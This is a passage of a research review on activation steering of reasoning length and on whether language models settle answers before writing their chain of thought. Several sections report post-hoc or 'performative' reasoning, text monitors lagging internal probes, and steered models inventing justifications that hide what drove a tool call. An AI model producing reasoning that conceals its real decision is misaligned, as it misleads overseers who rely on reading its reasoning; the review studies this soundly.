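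In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove checks. They split the reasoning at blank lines, used keywords to find paragraphs that check the work or change the approach, and steered the model away from such paragraphs at every paragraph break. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) tried to make the steps terser. For 50 problems, they paired the model's own solution with a compact one that GPT-4o had written mostly in formulas. In one pair, about adding three polynomials, the model's solution took 603 tokens and GPT-4o's took 251. The model's solution also included a full recheck, so this contrast covers checks as well as wording.

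Steering can also change the score of the closing think tag, which makes the reasoning end earlier or later. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found this effect with a direction they computed at the opening tag, before the model had written any reasoning. Subtracting the direction shortened the reasoning but not the answer after it.

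Other methods start from length or speed without specifying how the reasoning should become shorter or longer. *ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared very short reasoning with long reasoning. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared fast and slow answers. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for a direction for overthinking. To remove noise, it kept only the part of that direction that lies in the low-dimensional region where the model's activations normally fall.

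| Method | Shorter side of the contrast | Longer side of the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL (Chen and colleagues) | Paragraphs that carry out the solution | Paragraphs that check it or change the approach |
| Activation-steered compression (Azizi and colleagues) | GPT-4o's compact solutions | The model's own solutions to the same problems |
| Difficulty direction (Sheng and colleagues) | The easiest problems | Harder problems |
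| ThinkEdit (Sun and colleagues) | Reasoning under 100 tokens | Reasoning over 1,000 tokens |
| Thinking-speed control (Lin and colleagues) | Fast answers | Slow answers to the same questions |
| Manifold steering (Huang and colleagues) | States without overthinking | States with overthinking |

The contrast also determines what the direction represents besides length. Sun and colleagues' short and long texts answer different questions, so their direction may partly represent how hard a question is. Lin and colleagues avoid this by using the same questions on both sides of the contrast. Azizi and colleagues' direction will include whatever else distinguishes GPT-4o's style from the model's own. Still, a rough contrast can be enough to control length. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025), a direction computed from a long and a short solution to one problem could both lengthen and shorten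 a model's reasoning.

### Accuracy does not simply follow length

SEAL shortened the reasoning of the smallest distilled R1 model on MATH-500 from 4,526 to 3,154 tokens, and accuracy rose from 67.0% to 78.0%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, length fell from 3,389 to 2,661 tokens and accuracy rose from 85.8% to 89.4%. The smaller model probably improved partly because steering stopped some runs from repeating themselves until they hit the length limit. Chen and colleagues always took the most likely next token, which makes such loops more common. Sun and colleagues, who averaged ten runs, measured 82.2% for the smaller model without steering.

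Sun and colleagues steered the same small model and two larger ones along a direction of their own. Pushing towards shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in all three. Pushing towards longer reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by about 10 points, but lowered the smallest model's by about as much. SEAL, by contrast, had shortened the smallest model's reasoning and made the model more accurate. This may be because SEAL's direction targets checks, while Sun and colleagues' direction pushes towards answers of under 100 tokens, which may leave out steps of the solution itself.

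Sun and colleagues then edited the weights of the 2% of attention heads that contributed most to the short-reasoning direction, so that those heads no longer added that direction to the residual stream. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.3% to 89.0%, although its reasoning became only 3.6% longer on average across all their tests. Such a large gain with so little extra text suggests that the direction affects more than length.

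Lin and colleagues first shortened the reasoning without steering. A distilled model's shortest responses began with words like "To" and its longest with "Okay", so they put "To" after the opening think tag. This made the reasoning 5.4 times shorter on average and kept about 60% of the original accuracy. Steering gave them finer control. When they steered towards fast thinking, accuracy was 8 to 11 points higher than when they cut the normal reasoning off at the same length, so the steered text contained something that the cut-off text lacked. Steering towards slow thinking raised accuracy by up to 1.5 points on average.

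These results do not always carry over to other models. Azizi and colleagues reported 67% shorter reasoning on GSM8K for the distilled Llama model, with accuracy up by 0.2 points. Their formula chooses the largest steering strength that keeps the change in next-token probabilities below a fixed limit. *Steer2Edit* (2026) retested the method on Qwen3-4B-Thinking and found essentially no change in length or accuracy, because the formula chose too small a strength. The retest also used different compact solutions, so it wasn't an exact repetition.

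Steering can lengthen the text without adding reasoning. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) describes steering activations towards or away from the region they approach as a solution ends. At low strengths, this shortened or lengthened the reasoning and changed accuracy by about one point. At high strengths, the additional text was mostly repetition.

### Where in the network length is controlled

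In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that control reasoning length in the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has 28 layers, and in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which has 36. They gave each model 200 word problems, asking once for detailed reasoning and once for concise reasoning, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. To interpret the difference at each layer, they applied the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores.

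| Group of layers | Distilled Qwen model | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | What the token scores show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length control | 8–15 | 11–22 | The difference between the prompts comes to favour "detailed" over "concise" |
| Turning points | 16–21 | 23–27 | Before a "Wait", words such as "but" and "so" become likely |
| Visible reflection | 22–27 | 28–35 | "Wait" itself becomes likely |

The requests contained the words "detailed" and "concise", so finding those words in the difference is weak evidence of length control. The interventions by Du and colleagues are stronger evidence. Adding the direction in the length-control layers made "but" more likely relative to "so" in the next group of layers, and "Wait" more likely in the last group. Subtracting it had the opposite effects. Steering the length-control layers also changed length more reliably than steering other groups of similar size,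 and including neighbouring layers made the text break down more often. However, the word lists for turning points and reflection overlap, so some of the agreement between the two later groups comes from the shared words.

Sun and colleagues also found the largest effects on length in the middle layers when they steered one layer at a time. But SEAL works at layer 20 of the same distilled Qwen model, among the layers where "but" competes with "so". Steering after the length-control layers can apparently still change length, by influencing whether the next paragraph continues the reasoning or revisits it.

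### VERS: a direction from 35 points of doubt

*VERS*, a method by Ihor Vitenko, also targets checks in the reasoning, but it gets its steering direction from edited text. Vitenko trained a natural language autoencoder for layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B. This is a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from that description.

The direction comes from the model's correct solution to a single competition problem about the area of a heptagon. In that solution, 35 paragraph breaks are followed by a word such as "Wait" or "But". Just before one of these breaks, the model calculates an area of 624 for a shape whose given area is 288, and just after it, the model points out the contradiction.

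At each of the 35 breaks, the autoencoder described the activation in a few short paragraphs. The last was a prediction of what the model would write next, often a doubt. Vitenko replaced this paragraph with a fixed prediction that the solution would simply go on, for example with "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows," and kept the others. The autoencoder turned both the original and edited descriptions back into activations. For each break, Vitenko then subtracted the original description's activation from the edited one's.

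Vitenko scaled each difference to length 1, averaged the 35 results and scaled the average to length 1 again to get the direction N. To steer other solutions, VERS scales N to the length of each activation (α = 1) and adds it. It does this only at paragraph breaks inside the reasoning, starting with the 256th generated token, and at every such break, whether or not the model was about to express doubt.

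A test of single edits suggests that an edit's effect depends on its meaning. Just before a "Wait", the unsteered model began the next paragraph with doubt in 96.5% of cases. Adding the vector difference produced by editing one description, at a quarter of the usual strength, lowered this to 74.2%, while a random vector lowered it only to 94.1%. Before ordinary paragraphs, an edit that predicted doubt raised the share from 8.8% to 35.1%.

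The table shows the effect of N on whole solutions. A fitted linear map carried the direction over to the larger models.

| Test | Model | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-1.7B | 45.8% | −0.82 points |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-1.7B | 31.3% | −3.05 points |
| 128 competition problems | Qwen3-1.7B | 14.1% | −7.0 points |
| 128 competition problems | Qwen3-8B | 11.1% | −3.2 points |
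| 128 competition problems | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.6% | −5.4 points |
| 128 competition problems | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22.5% | −5.6 points |

VERS lowers accuracy more on harder problems. On MATH-500, it made no difference to accuracy on the easiest of the five levels and lowered it by 8.2 points on the hardest.

Three random vectors of the same magnitude made the MATH-500 solutions 5% to 8% longer, so the shortening depends on the vector's direction. Steering with an ordinary difference of means between breaks before "Wait" and other breaks shortened the solutions by 20.1% and lowered the score by 1.45 points. In a separate test on 150 questions, both directions removed about 90% of the doubt paragraphs, but N shortened the typical reasoning by 55% and the difference of means by only 27%. So N must do more than remove visible doubt, such as making the steps terser or ending the reasoning sooner.

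It is less clear how much the descriptions contribute. This autoencoder recovers only about 30% of the variation in activations from reasoning, and one description included a quotation that does not appear in the solution. Vitenko did not test whether sentences about checking and continuing that were written by hand, rather than generated from activations, would give an equally good direction.

### Why VERS cannot spare the useful checks

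To find out which checks help, Vitenko took 1,000 unsteered solutions and made the model give its current answer just before and just after each episode of doubt. The solutions contained 43,539 episodes, each at most four paragraphs long.

| Answer before → after | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1.8% |
| Right → right | 41.4% |
| Wrong → wrong | 55.6% |
| Right → wrong | 1.2% |

The model's answer was already right before 42.6% of the doubt paragraphs, and in 97% of those cases the check left it unchanged. Checks rarely corrected a wrong answer. The answer was wrong both before and after more than half of the doubt paragraphs, so most doubts did not follow a correct answer. A check that doesn't change the answer might still confirm a condition or prevent a later mistake.

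A fixed direction such as N cannot separate these cases. Vitenko built a new direction only from doubts that had left a right answer unchanged. It had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 with directions built from useful doubts or from all doubts, and steering with it saved about as many tokens and lost about as much accuracy as steering with N. The average activation before a doubt seems to be nearly the same for useful and useless doubts.

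Individual activations contain some information about whether a check will be useful. Vitenko trained a probe to predict, at each paragraph break, whether a check that repairs a wrong answer would come next. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.84. This means that if we randomly pick one break that comes before such a check and one that doesn't, the probe gives the first a higher score 84% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

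Vitenko used the probe as a gate that switched the steering off at each high-scoring break and the next three breaks. This did not help, largely because only about 50 in 10,000 breaks come before a useful check. The highest-scoring 10% of breaks triggered the gate. Out of 10,000 breaks, these 1,000 included about 18 of the 50 that came before a useful check (36.6%). At the other 980 or so, switching the steering off let the model express doubt when no useful check was about to start.

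On 400 hard problems, the gated version reached 86.75% accuracy and saved 20.1% of the tokens. Steering that skipped about as many breaks, chosen at random, reached 87.75% and saved 29.5%. The gate preserved twice as many useful episodes per solution as random skipping (0.48 compared with 0.24), but it also preserved more episodes that left a right answer unchanged (7.6 compared with 2.9).

Missing checks may not explain all of the lost accuracy. On the competition problems, steering made the 1.7-billion-parameter model switch into Chinese in 37% of its solutions, which suggests that disturbing the model's internal features may itself do some harm. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) raises a related problem with all one-way steering, which is that pushing a model away from overthinking without a target can make it think too little.

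Lin and colleagues used a different signal, how much the next-token predictions changed between early and late layers, to estimate how difficult each passage was. They then steered towards fast thinking in easy passages and slow thinking in difficult ones. This used 8.6% fewer tokens on average, a much smaller saving than VERS achieves, but average accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

### Asking for less reasoning

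A user can also ask for short reasoning, for example by choosing gpt-oss's low reasoning level. Vitenko compared VERS with a system prompt containing instructions to solve problems concisely and not repeat calculations or explanations.

| Test | VERS | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all 1,319 problems | 45.8% saved, −0.82 points | 34.9% saved, −0.09 points |
| GSM8K, 322 mostly harder problems | 51.0% saved, −0.16 points | 32.1% saved, +2.64 points |
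| MATH-500 | 31.3% saved, −3.05 points | 23.9% saved, −1.75 points |

VERS saves more tokens than the prompt, but the prompt lowers accuracy less and requires no access to the weights. In other models, though, prompting can lower accuracy considerably. When Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *S3-CoT*, asked the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for efficient reasoning, its output on GSM8K fell from 1,710 tokens to 512 and its accuracy from 93.3% to 84.3%. On a set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 90.8% to 83.3% although the output became only 3% shorter.

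Asking a model to be brief may work partly through the same internal path as steering. In the study of length-control layers, adding "Be concise" to the prompt moved activations in those layers in the same direction as steering towards quick thinking. The resulting texts can still differ. On MATH-500, the prompt removed only 29% of the doubt paragraphs, while VERS removed 89%, so much of the shortening from the prompt must have come from cutting other text.

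### Was the removed text unnecessary?

If a steered model writes only "17 × 6 is 102" and answers 102, it can reach that answer without writing a check. The check it wrote in the original run may still have influenced the answer there. Steering also changes the model's activations, so its state was not quite the same in the two runs.

A model can also keep checking its work without its usual words of doubt. On a problem about the area of an ellipse, the unsteered 1.7-billion-parameter model used 3,682 tokens and expressed doubt in 13 paragraphs. With VERS at half strength, it used 2,603 tokens and no words that expressed doubt, but it still made one geometric check. When Vitenko instead blocked words such as "Wait" at the start of paragraphs, the model kept checking, but in Chinese. All three solutions gave the correct answer, 15π.

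Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than equal answers, because a method may correct some answers and make others wrong. Even when steering doesn't change the answer to one problem, the kind of text it removes may be essential on another. Vitenko tested this on 387 development questions by letting the model reason until it had given the same answer at four consecutive paragraph breaks, then continuing from that point in different ways.

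| Continuation | Accuracy | Further reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5% | None |
| End the reasoning and let the model write its answer | 49.4% | None |
| Continue normally | 53.2% | 2,388 tokens |
| Continue with VERS | 53.0% | 588 tokens |

Stopping the reasoning once the same answer had appeared four times, and returning that answer, lowered accuracy by 13.7 points. Letting the model write out its answer before returning it recovered most of the loss, so the model can make some corrections outside the reasoning. VERS removed three quarters of the reasoning beyond that point with little change in average accuracy, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of up to 3.2 points. The remaining 588 tokens could still include the ones that corrected a wrong answer.

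## Whether the decision comes before the reasoning

If a model's answer is set before it starts to write, the written reasoning cannot have produced that answer. Researchers have looked for such early decisions by trying to predict the final answer from the model's internal state before or during the reasoning. Some have then shifted that state along the direction that predicts the answer to see whether the answer changes.

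### Three ways to find an answer early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the full DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on four-option multiple-choice questions. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a checked version of MMLU, and the harder ones from GPQA Diamond. At successive points in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

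| Method | What it has access to | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | Activations at all tokens so far | A small trained network learns which tokens to give most weight and outputs a probability for each option |
| Forced answer | The model itself | The researchers cut the reasoning off, make the model answer at once and compare the probabilities of the four letters |
| Monitor | Only the text so far | Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, names the option the text is heading for, or replies that it can't tell yet |

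The researchers forced R1 to answer by inserting a closing think tag and the beginning of an answer, ending at the quotation mark just before the letter, so that the model had to supply the letter next. They told the monitor not to solve the question itself and to treat mere discussion of an option as neutral. The monitor's accuracy therefore depends on how well the coming answer can be predicted from the text.

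An ordinary linear probe, which uses a single activation, could barely predict the final answer. On R1's reasoning about MMLU-Redux, it reached 31.9%, while the attention probe reached 88.0%. The final answer seems to be readable at some tokens but not others, and the attention probe can learn which tokens to use.

### How far the text lags behind

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative reasoning, because the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer that the researchers can already extract.

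To put a number on the difference, they compared how fast the accuracy of two methods rises as the reasoning proceeds:

gap = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% over the reasoning, while the monitor's rises from 20% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so the gap is 0.6. If both rise from 30% to 90%, the gap is 0. The gap measures how much the monitor catches up with the probe, so it is also 0 if the probe goes from 60% to 100% and the monitor from 20% to 60%, even though the probe is 40 points ahead throughout.

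| Model | Comparison | MMLU-Redux | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Forced answer and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Forced answer and monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

On the harder questions, the gap almost disappears for R1, but about half of it remains for gpt-oss-120b. The probe is less reliable there because the researchers trained it on MMLU-Redux, and it was right only 50.7% of the time on gpt-oss's GPQA reasoning. But the forced answer, which needs no training, gives a similar figure. All of these numbers depend on the monitor, which was instructed to reply that it couldn't tell rather than guess too early. A monitor instructed to guess earlier would probably have caught up sooner.

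Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. In the distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe stayed near chance at first and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Its average accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 55% for that model, 73% for the distilled model with 32 billion parameters and 88% for the full R1. Smaller models may need written reasoning to reach answers that larger models can recall.

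One of R1's performative responses was to a question about what the term "New World Order" means. The probe was more than 90% confident of R1's final answer before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Another question asked what a line of Python 3 code would print. R1 leaned towards the option that would be right in Python 2, and the probe became 90% confident of it. At step 38, R1 wrote about how Python 3 differs, and both its written reasoning and the probe's prediction changed.

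### Backtracking and changes of belief

The Python example suggests that a written change of course can coincide with an internal one. To test this more widely, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label the steps in which a model backtracked, had a sudden insight or reconsidered something. They then selected the responses in which the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout.

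R1 changed course in this sense 0.020 times per step in the confident responses and 0.045 times per step in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. The paper's abstract states that such changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief, but this overstates the result, since they were still about half as frequent in the confident responses. Hard questions may also explain some of the difference, because they could cause both low confidence and more reconsideration.

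The timing was inconsistent. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within the ten steps after the probe's top probability jumped by 20 percentage points as it was without such a jump, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, reconsideration seemed to come before the jumps in some comparisons and after them in others, and the results depended heavily on the chosen window and threshold. So a "Wait" is more common in responses where the model's internal state is unsettled, but it does not reliably mark when that state changes.

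### Stopping when the answer is readable

If the final answer can be read early, the model could stop reasoning at that point. Boppana and colleagues ended R1's reasoning as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's option as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, this kept 97% of the original performance and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the performance and used 50% fewer tokens. In the abstract, they report token reductions of up to 80% and 30%, respectively, with similar accuracy, presumably for other thresholds.

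These savings do not extend to every kind of problem. Vitenko's small model lost 13.7 points when it had to return an answer it had already given at four consecutive paragraph breaks.

Two other groups made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases, and that the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, after the researchers smoothed out brief flips, the answer never differed from the one the model gave with no reasoning. When the task was to choose a tool, the answer almost never changed.

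Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, left out problems the model could answer correctly without reasoning. In the rest, the model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. It came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning, depending on the test, whereas in Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B it often came after only 13% to 23%. The timing depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the problems.

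Scalena and colleagues also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. The answer stayed intact in 61% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the model could still read the correct earlier part when they changed the later part. When they changed the earlier part, they removed everything after the jump, so the model had no correct text to rely on.

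### Steering the decision to call a tool

A signal that predicts a decision does not necessarily cause it. To test for causation, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, steered an early signal that predicts whether a model will call one of the tools listed in the prompt. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on requests from the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks. Both benchmarks include requests that none of the available tools can fulfil.

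Linear probes trained on the activation just before the first token of reasoning predicted the model's decision with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. The AUC dropped after about 5% of the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The prediction before the reasoning agreed with the prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

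The steering direction was the difference between the mean activations, at the same position, in cases where the model went on to call a tool and cases where it did not. The researchers added or subtracted this direction while the model processed the prompt and at every token it generated. The table gives the flip rates at the highest steering strength, from 100 requests for each direction of steering.

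| Model and benchmark | Tool call became no call | No call became tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, although one rate at the lowest strength was 3%. As a control direction, the researchers used the difference between "true" and "false" in an unrelated logic task, with activations of similar size. Adding it flipped no decisions, so the effect depends on which direction they add. This result also suggests that few decisions would have changed if the researchers had simply run the model again.

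Steering usually made the reasoning longer. The paper separates flipped from unflipped decisions for each model, benchmark and direction of steering, and the average length rose in 13 of the 16 resulting groups, to as much as 2.3 times the original. In all eight comparisons, the decisions that flipped had longer reasoning before steering than those that did not. When the researchers steered Qwen3-4B towards tool calls on When2Call, for example, the decisions that flipped had averaged 420 tokens of reasoning before steering, and the others 158. Steering seems to have worked best on decisions that were already difficult for the model.

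### "Play baby Shark"

In one request, a user wrote "play baby Shark", and the only tool was a function called set_volume. Before the reasoning began, the probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that the function could change the volume but not play music, and it told the user that it couldn't play the song.

With the tool-call direction added at a strength of 12, the model again began by writing that set_volume adjusts the volume and that the request was about playing music. It then wrote "Wait, maybe", followed by the suggestion that the user might want the song and that set_volume might be the function for it. It ended by writing that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and made the call.

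The steered text contains the fact that should have prevented the call. The request doesn't mention a volume of 100, and the text gives no sign that the added direction was the actual influence. A reader who didn't know about the steering would see an ordinary bad inference.

Steering away from tool calls added doubts to the model's reasoning. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.9992, and the unsteered model made the call after five sentences. The steered model wrote 2.87 times as much, including doubts about whether the function also needed the name of the state, and then requested more details from the user. For a question about the weather in Quintana Roo, similar doubts made the reasoning 3.57 times as long, but the model still made the same call as before.

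To see how common these patterns were, the researchers had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare steered with unsteered responses and choose one of six labels. The two judges agreed on 62% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the setting. They agreed on the label for 161 new tool calls in total. In 108 of these, the model invented support for the call, such as a default value or a user intention. In another 48, it noted an obstacle and then dismissed it, as in the baby Shark example.

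The judges agreed on 88 cases in which the model dropped a tool call, and only four of these involved invented support. In the others, the model wavered, hedged at length or argued smoothly for the new decision. Dropping a call rarely requires invention because the model can nearly always cite a detail that the user left out, whereas calling an unsuitable tool needs some invented justification. The judges knew which response the researchers had steered and in which direction, and this may have influenced their labels.

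### Steering yes-or-no answers

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, describes a similar experiment on five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models can follow instructions to reason step by step, but they have not had the reinforcement learning that produces long reasoning. The four tasks were to spot anachronisms, check logical deductions, judge whether behaviour was acceptable and judge whether sentences about sports were plausible.

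Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the activation at the final colon. Its AUC was at least 0.98 for anachronisms and social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for sports and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning also helped most on deduction, where Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.6%. On that task, the models apparently worked out more of the answer while writing.

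The researchers then added the probe's direction at every token after the prompt. In every model, this flipped answers more often than adding a random perpendicular direction of the same length. The difference was largest in the two biggest models, because the random direction affected them less. With strong steering, the flip rate for the random direction tended to level off near 50%, as one would expect if the model were damaged and choosing at random between two answers. A 50% flip rate would therefore be weak evidence that the probe's direction controls the answer if the random direction flipped answers just as often.

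When steering produced a wrong answer, another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the stated premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them.

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

In one example of confabulation, the steered model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer that a sentence about him was plausible. In an example of non-entailment, the model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, but then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest.

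Many of the steered responses fit neither of these patterns. To check the judge's consistency, the researchers had it reclassify a random sample of 200 responses, and it gave 81.5% of them the same label. It had originally labeled 108 of the 200 as hallucinations, 47 as confabulations, 40 as non-entailments and 5 as sound reasoning. Those last 5 labels must be errors, because every answer was wrong. More than half of the flipped answers in the sample therefore came with reasoning that was both false and illogical. Hallucinations became more common at higher steering strengths, so many of these responses probably reflect damage from steering more than a tendency to argue for a chosen answer.

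### Why gpt-oss-20b gave a different result

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with gpt-oss-20b. Its answer was considerably harder to decode before the reasoning than in the other five models, except for anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. Steering flipped hardly any more answers than the random direction did, even for anachronisms.

| Models | Decision | Readable before the reasoning? | Effect of steering |
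|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 | Yes-or-no answer | Yes, but less so for deduction | Flips well above the control in most cases |
| Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B | Tool call | Yes | 11% to 79% flipped at the highest strength |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes-or-no answer | Clearly only for anachronisms | Almost no flips |
| gpt-oss-20b | Tool call | Yes | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b | Answer to an MMLU question | Yes | Not tested |

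Difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because the smaller models had answered the same questions and Boppana and colleagues found that larger models' answers are readable earlier. The kind of decision may matter more. Esakkiraja and colleagues could read gpt-oss-20b's tool-call decisions before the reasoning, although these early predictions agreed with the later ones less often than in their other two models. Datta and colleagues' finding that forced choices of a tool hardly ever change also suggests this. *Drop the Act* (2026), which describes a method of training models against performative reasoning, reports a consistent result. On its own scale, performativity before training was 0.527 for tool use but only 0.016 for MMLU-Redux.

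Cox and colleagues suggest training as the reason. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, so a reasoning model may settle more of its answer as it writes. The late jumps in confidence that Scalena and colleagues measured in gpt-oss-20b fit this account. But Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B are also reasoning models, and their early signals could be both read and steered. Cox and colleagues also argue that training could have the opposite effect, because a model that is confident from the start gains little from deriving its answer again and may learn to justify the answer it started with.

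Esakkiraja and colleagues left gpt-oss-20b out of their steering experiments because it has a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which steering can change which experts process a token. Zhang and colleagues support this concern with their finding that ordinary steering methods worked much better in Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model, when the original choice of experts was kept. Their own method raised the score on common misconceptions from 41.0% to 58.6%, averaged over six mixture-of-experts models. The architecture could therefore explain why steering failed, but not why the answer was hard to read, because reading an activation doesn't change which experts process a token. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and gemma-4-26B-A4B are also mixture-of-experts models, and their answers were readable or settled early.

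Limits of the method could explain both results. Cox and colleagues read one activation with a difference of means. In R1, a linear probe on single activations failed where the attention probe succeeded, so an attention probe might find early answers in gpt-oss-20b too. Goodfire found that the full R1 responded to steering only after it had written its usual opening words, and nobody has checked whether gpt-oss-20b behaves similarly.

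Different causes may well explain why the answer is hard to read and why steering fails to change it. In the anachronism task, the signal was easy to read but steering along it did nothing, so a lack of early information cannot fully explain why steering fails. Steering gpt-oss-20b's tool calls with and without Zhang and colleagues' correction would show whether the architecture or the type of decision matters more.

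### What a readable answer can mean

A model has decided, in the strong sense, once nothing it writes afterward will change its answer. A probe can correctly predict the answer before that point for several reasons.

The probe may pick up a property of the question. If a prompt lists no tool that fits the request, an activation that represents this mismatch predicts that the model will not call a tool, but the model may not have drawn that conclusion yet. Cox and colleagues similarly think that the directions their probes found represent general concepts, such as "impossible" in the anachronism task, rather than a separate record of the chosen answer.

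The probe may also be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates. They looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. A probe trained to identify the name about to appear was correct 96.6% of the time. A probe trained to identify the final answer from the same activations was correct 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it, with probe accuracy rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens before to 85.7% one token before.

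Han and colleagues then tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with the type of attention probe that Boppana and colleagues had used, and found the reverse. The probe for the final answer beat a constant guess by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next option to be mentioned beat it by 23.0. Even before the text had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe beat the guess by 40.2 points. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it is unlikely that such probes simply compute the correct answer. The two experiments differ in task, model and type of probe, so it is unclear which difference caused the reversal.

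An answer read from a model's activations can also be an early tendency that changes before the final answer. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Jo used a language model trained to answer questions about activations to predict whether Qwen3-8B would say "walk" or "drive". Just before the recommendation, this tool predicted "walk" in five of the six tested responses that recommended driving, compared with 17% of the time on unrelated texts. Six responses only hint that the model initially tended towards walking and that reasoning sometimes overrode this. The tool may also have misread the activations, since its predictions were wrong immediately before the answer appeared.

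*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes predicting whether an answer will be correct from finding when the model's own preference stops changing. Forced answers are closer to the second, but they show only what the model would say if it had to stop at that point, which may still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning in their anachronism task with three dots, the models changed at most 14% of their answers. When they instead inserted reasoning with a subtle mistake, the models changed 52% to 78%. The early answer usually predicted the final one because the models' own reasoning seldom contradicted it, but different reasoning could still overturn it.

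### Does steering change an early decision?

Both steering studies took their direction from activations before the reasoning, but neither added it only at those tokens. Cox and colleagues added it at every token after the prompt, including the answer tokens. They acknowledge that their steering could therefore have biased the answer directly, without affecting any earlier decision. They had randomly assigned "yes" and "no" to the letters A and B, so the direction could not simply favour one letter, but it could still have favoured "yes" when the model chose its answer.

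Non-entailment cases, where the answer does not follow from the written reasoning, fit this possibility well. If the model's reasoning correctly concludes that the sports car is the oldest but the model then answers that it is the newest, steering may have acted only at the end. Cox and colleagues use such cases to argue that the effect does not have to pass through the written reasoning, but they concede that a direct bias on the answer would look the same.

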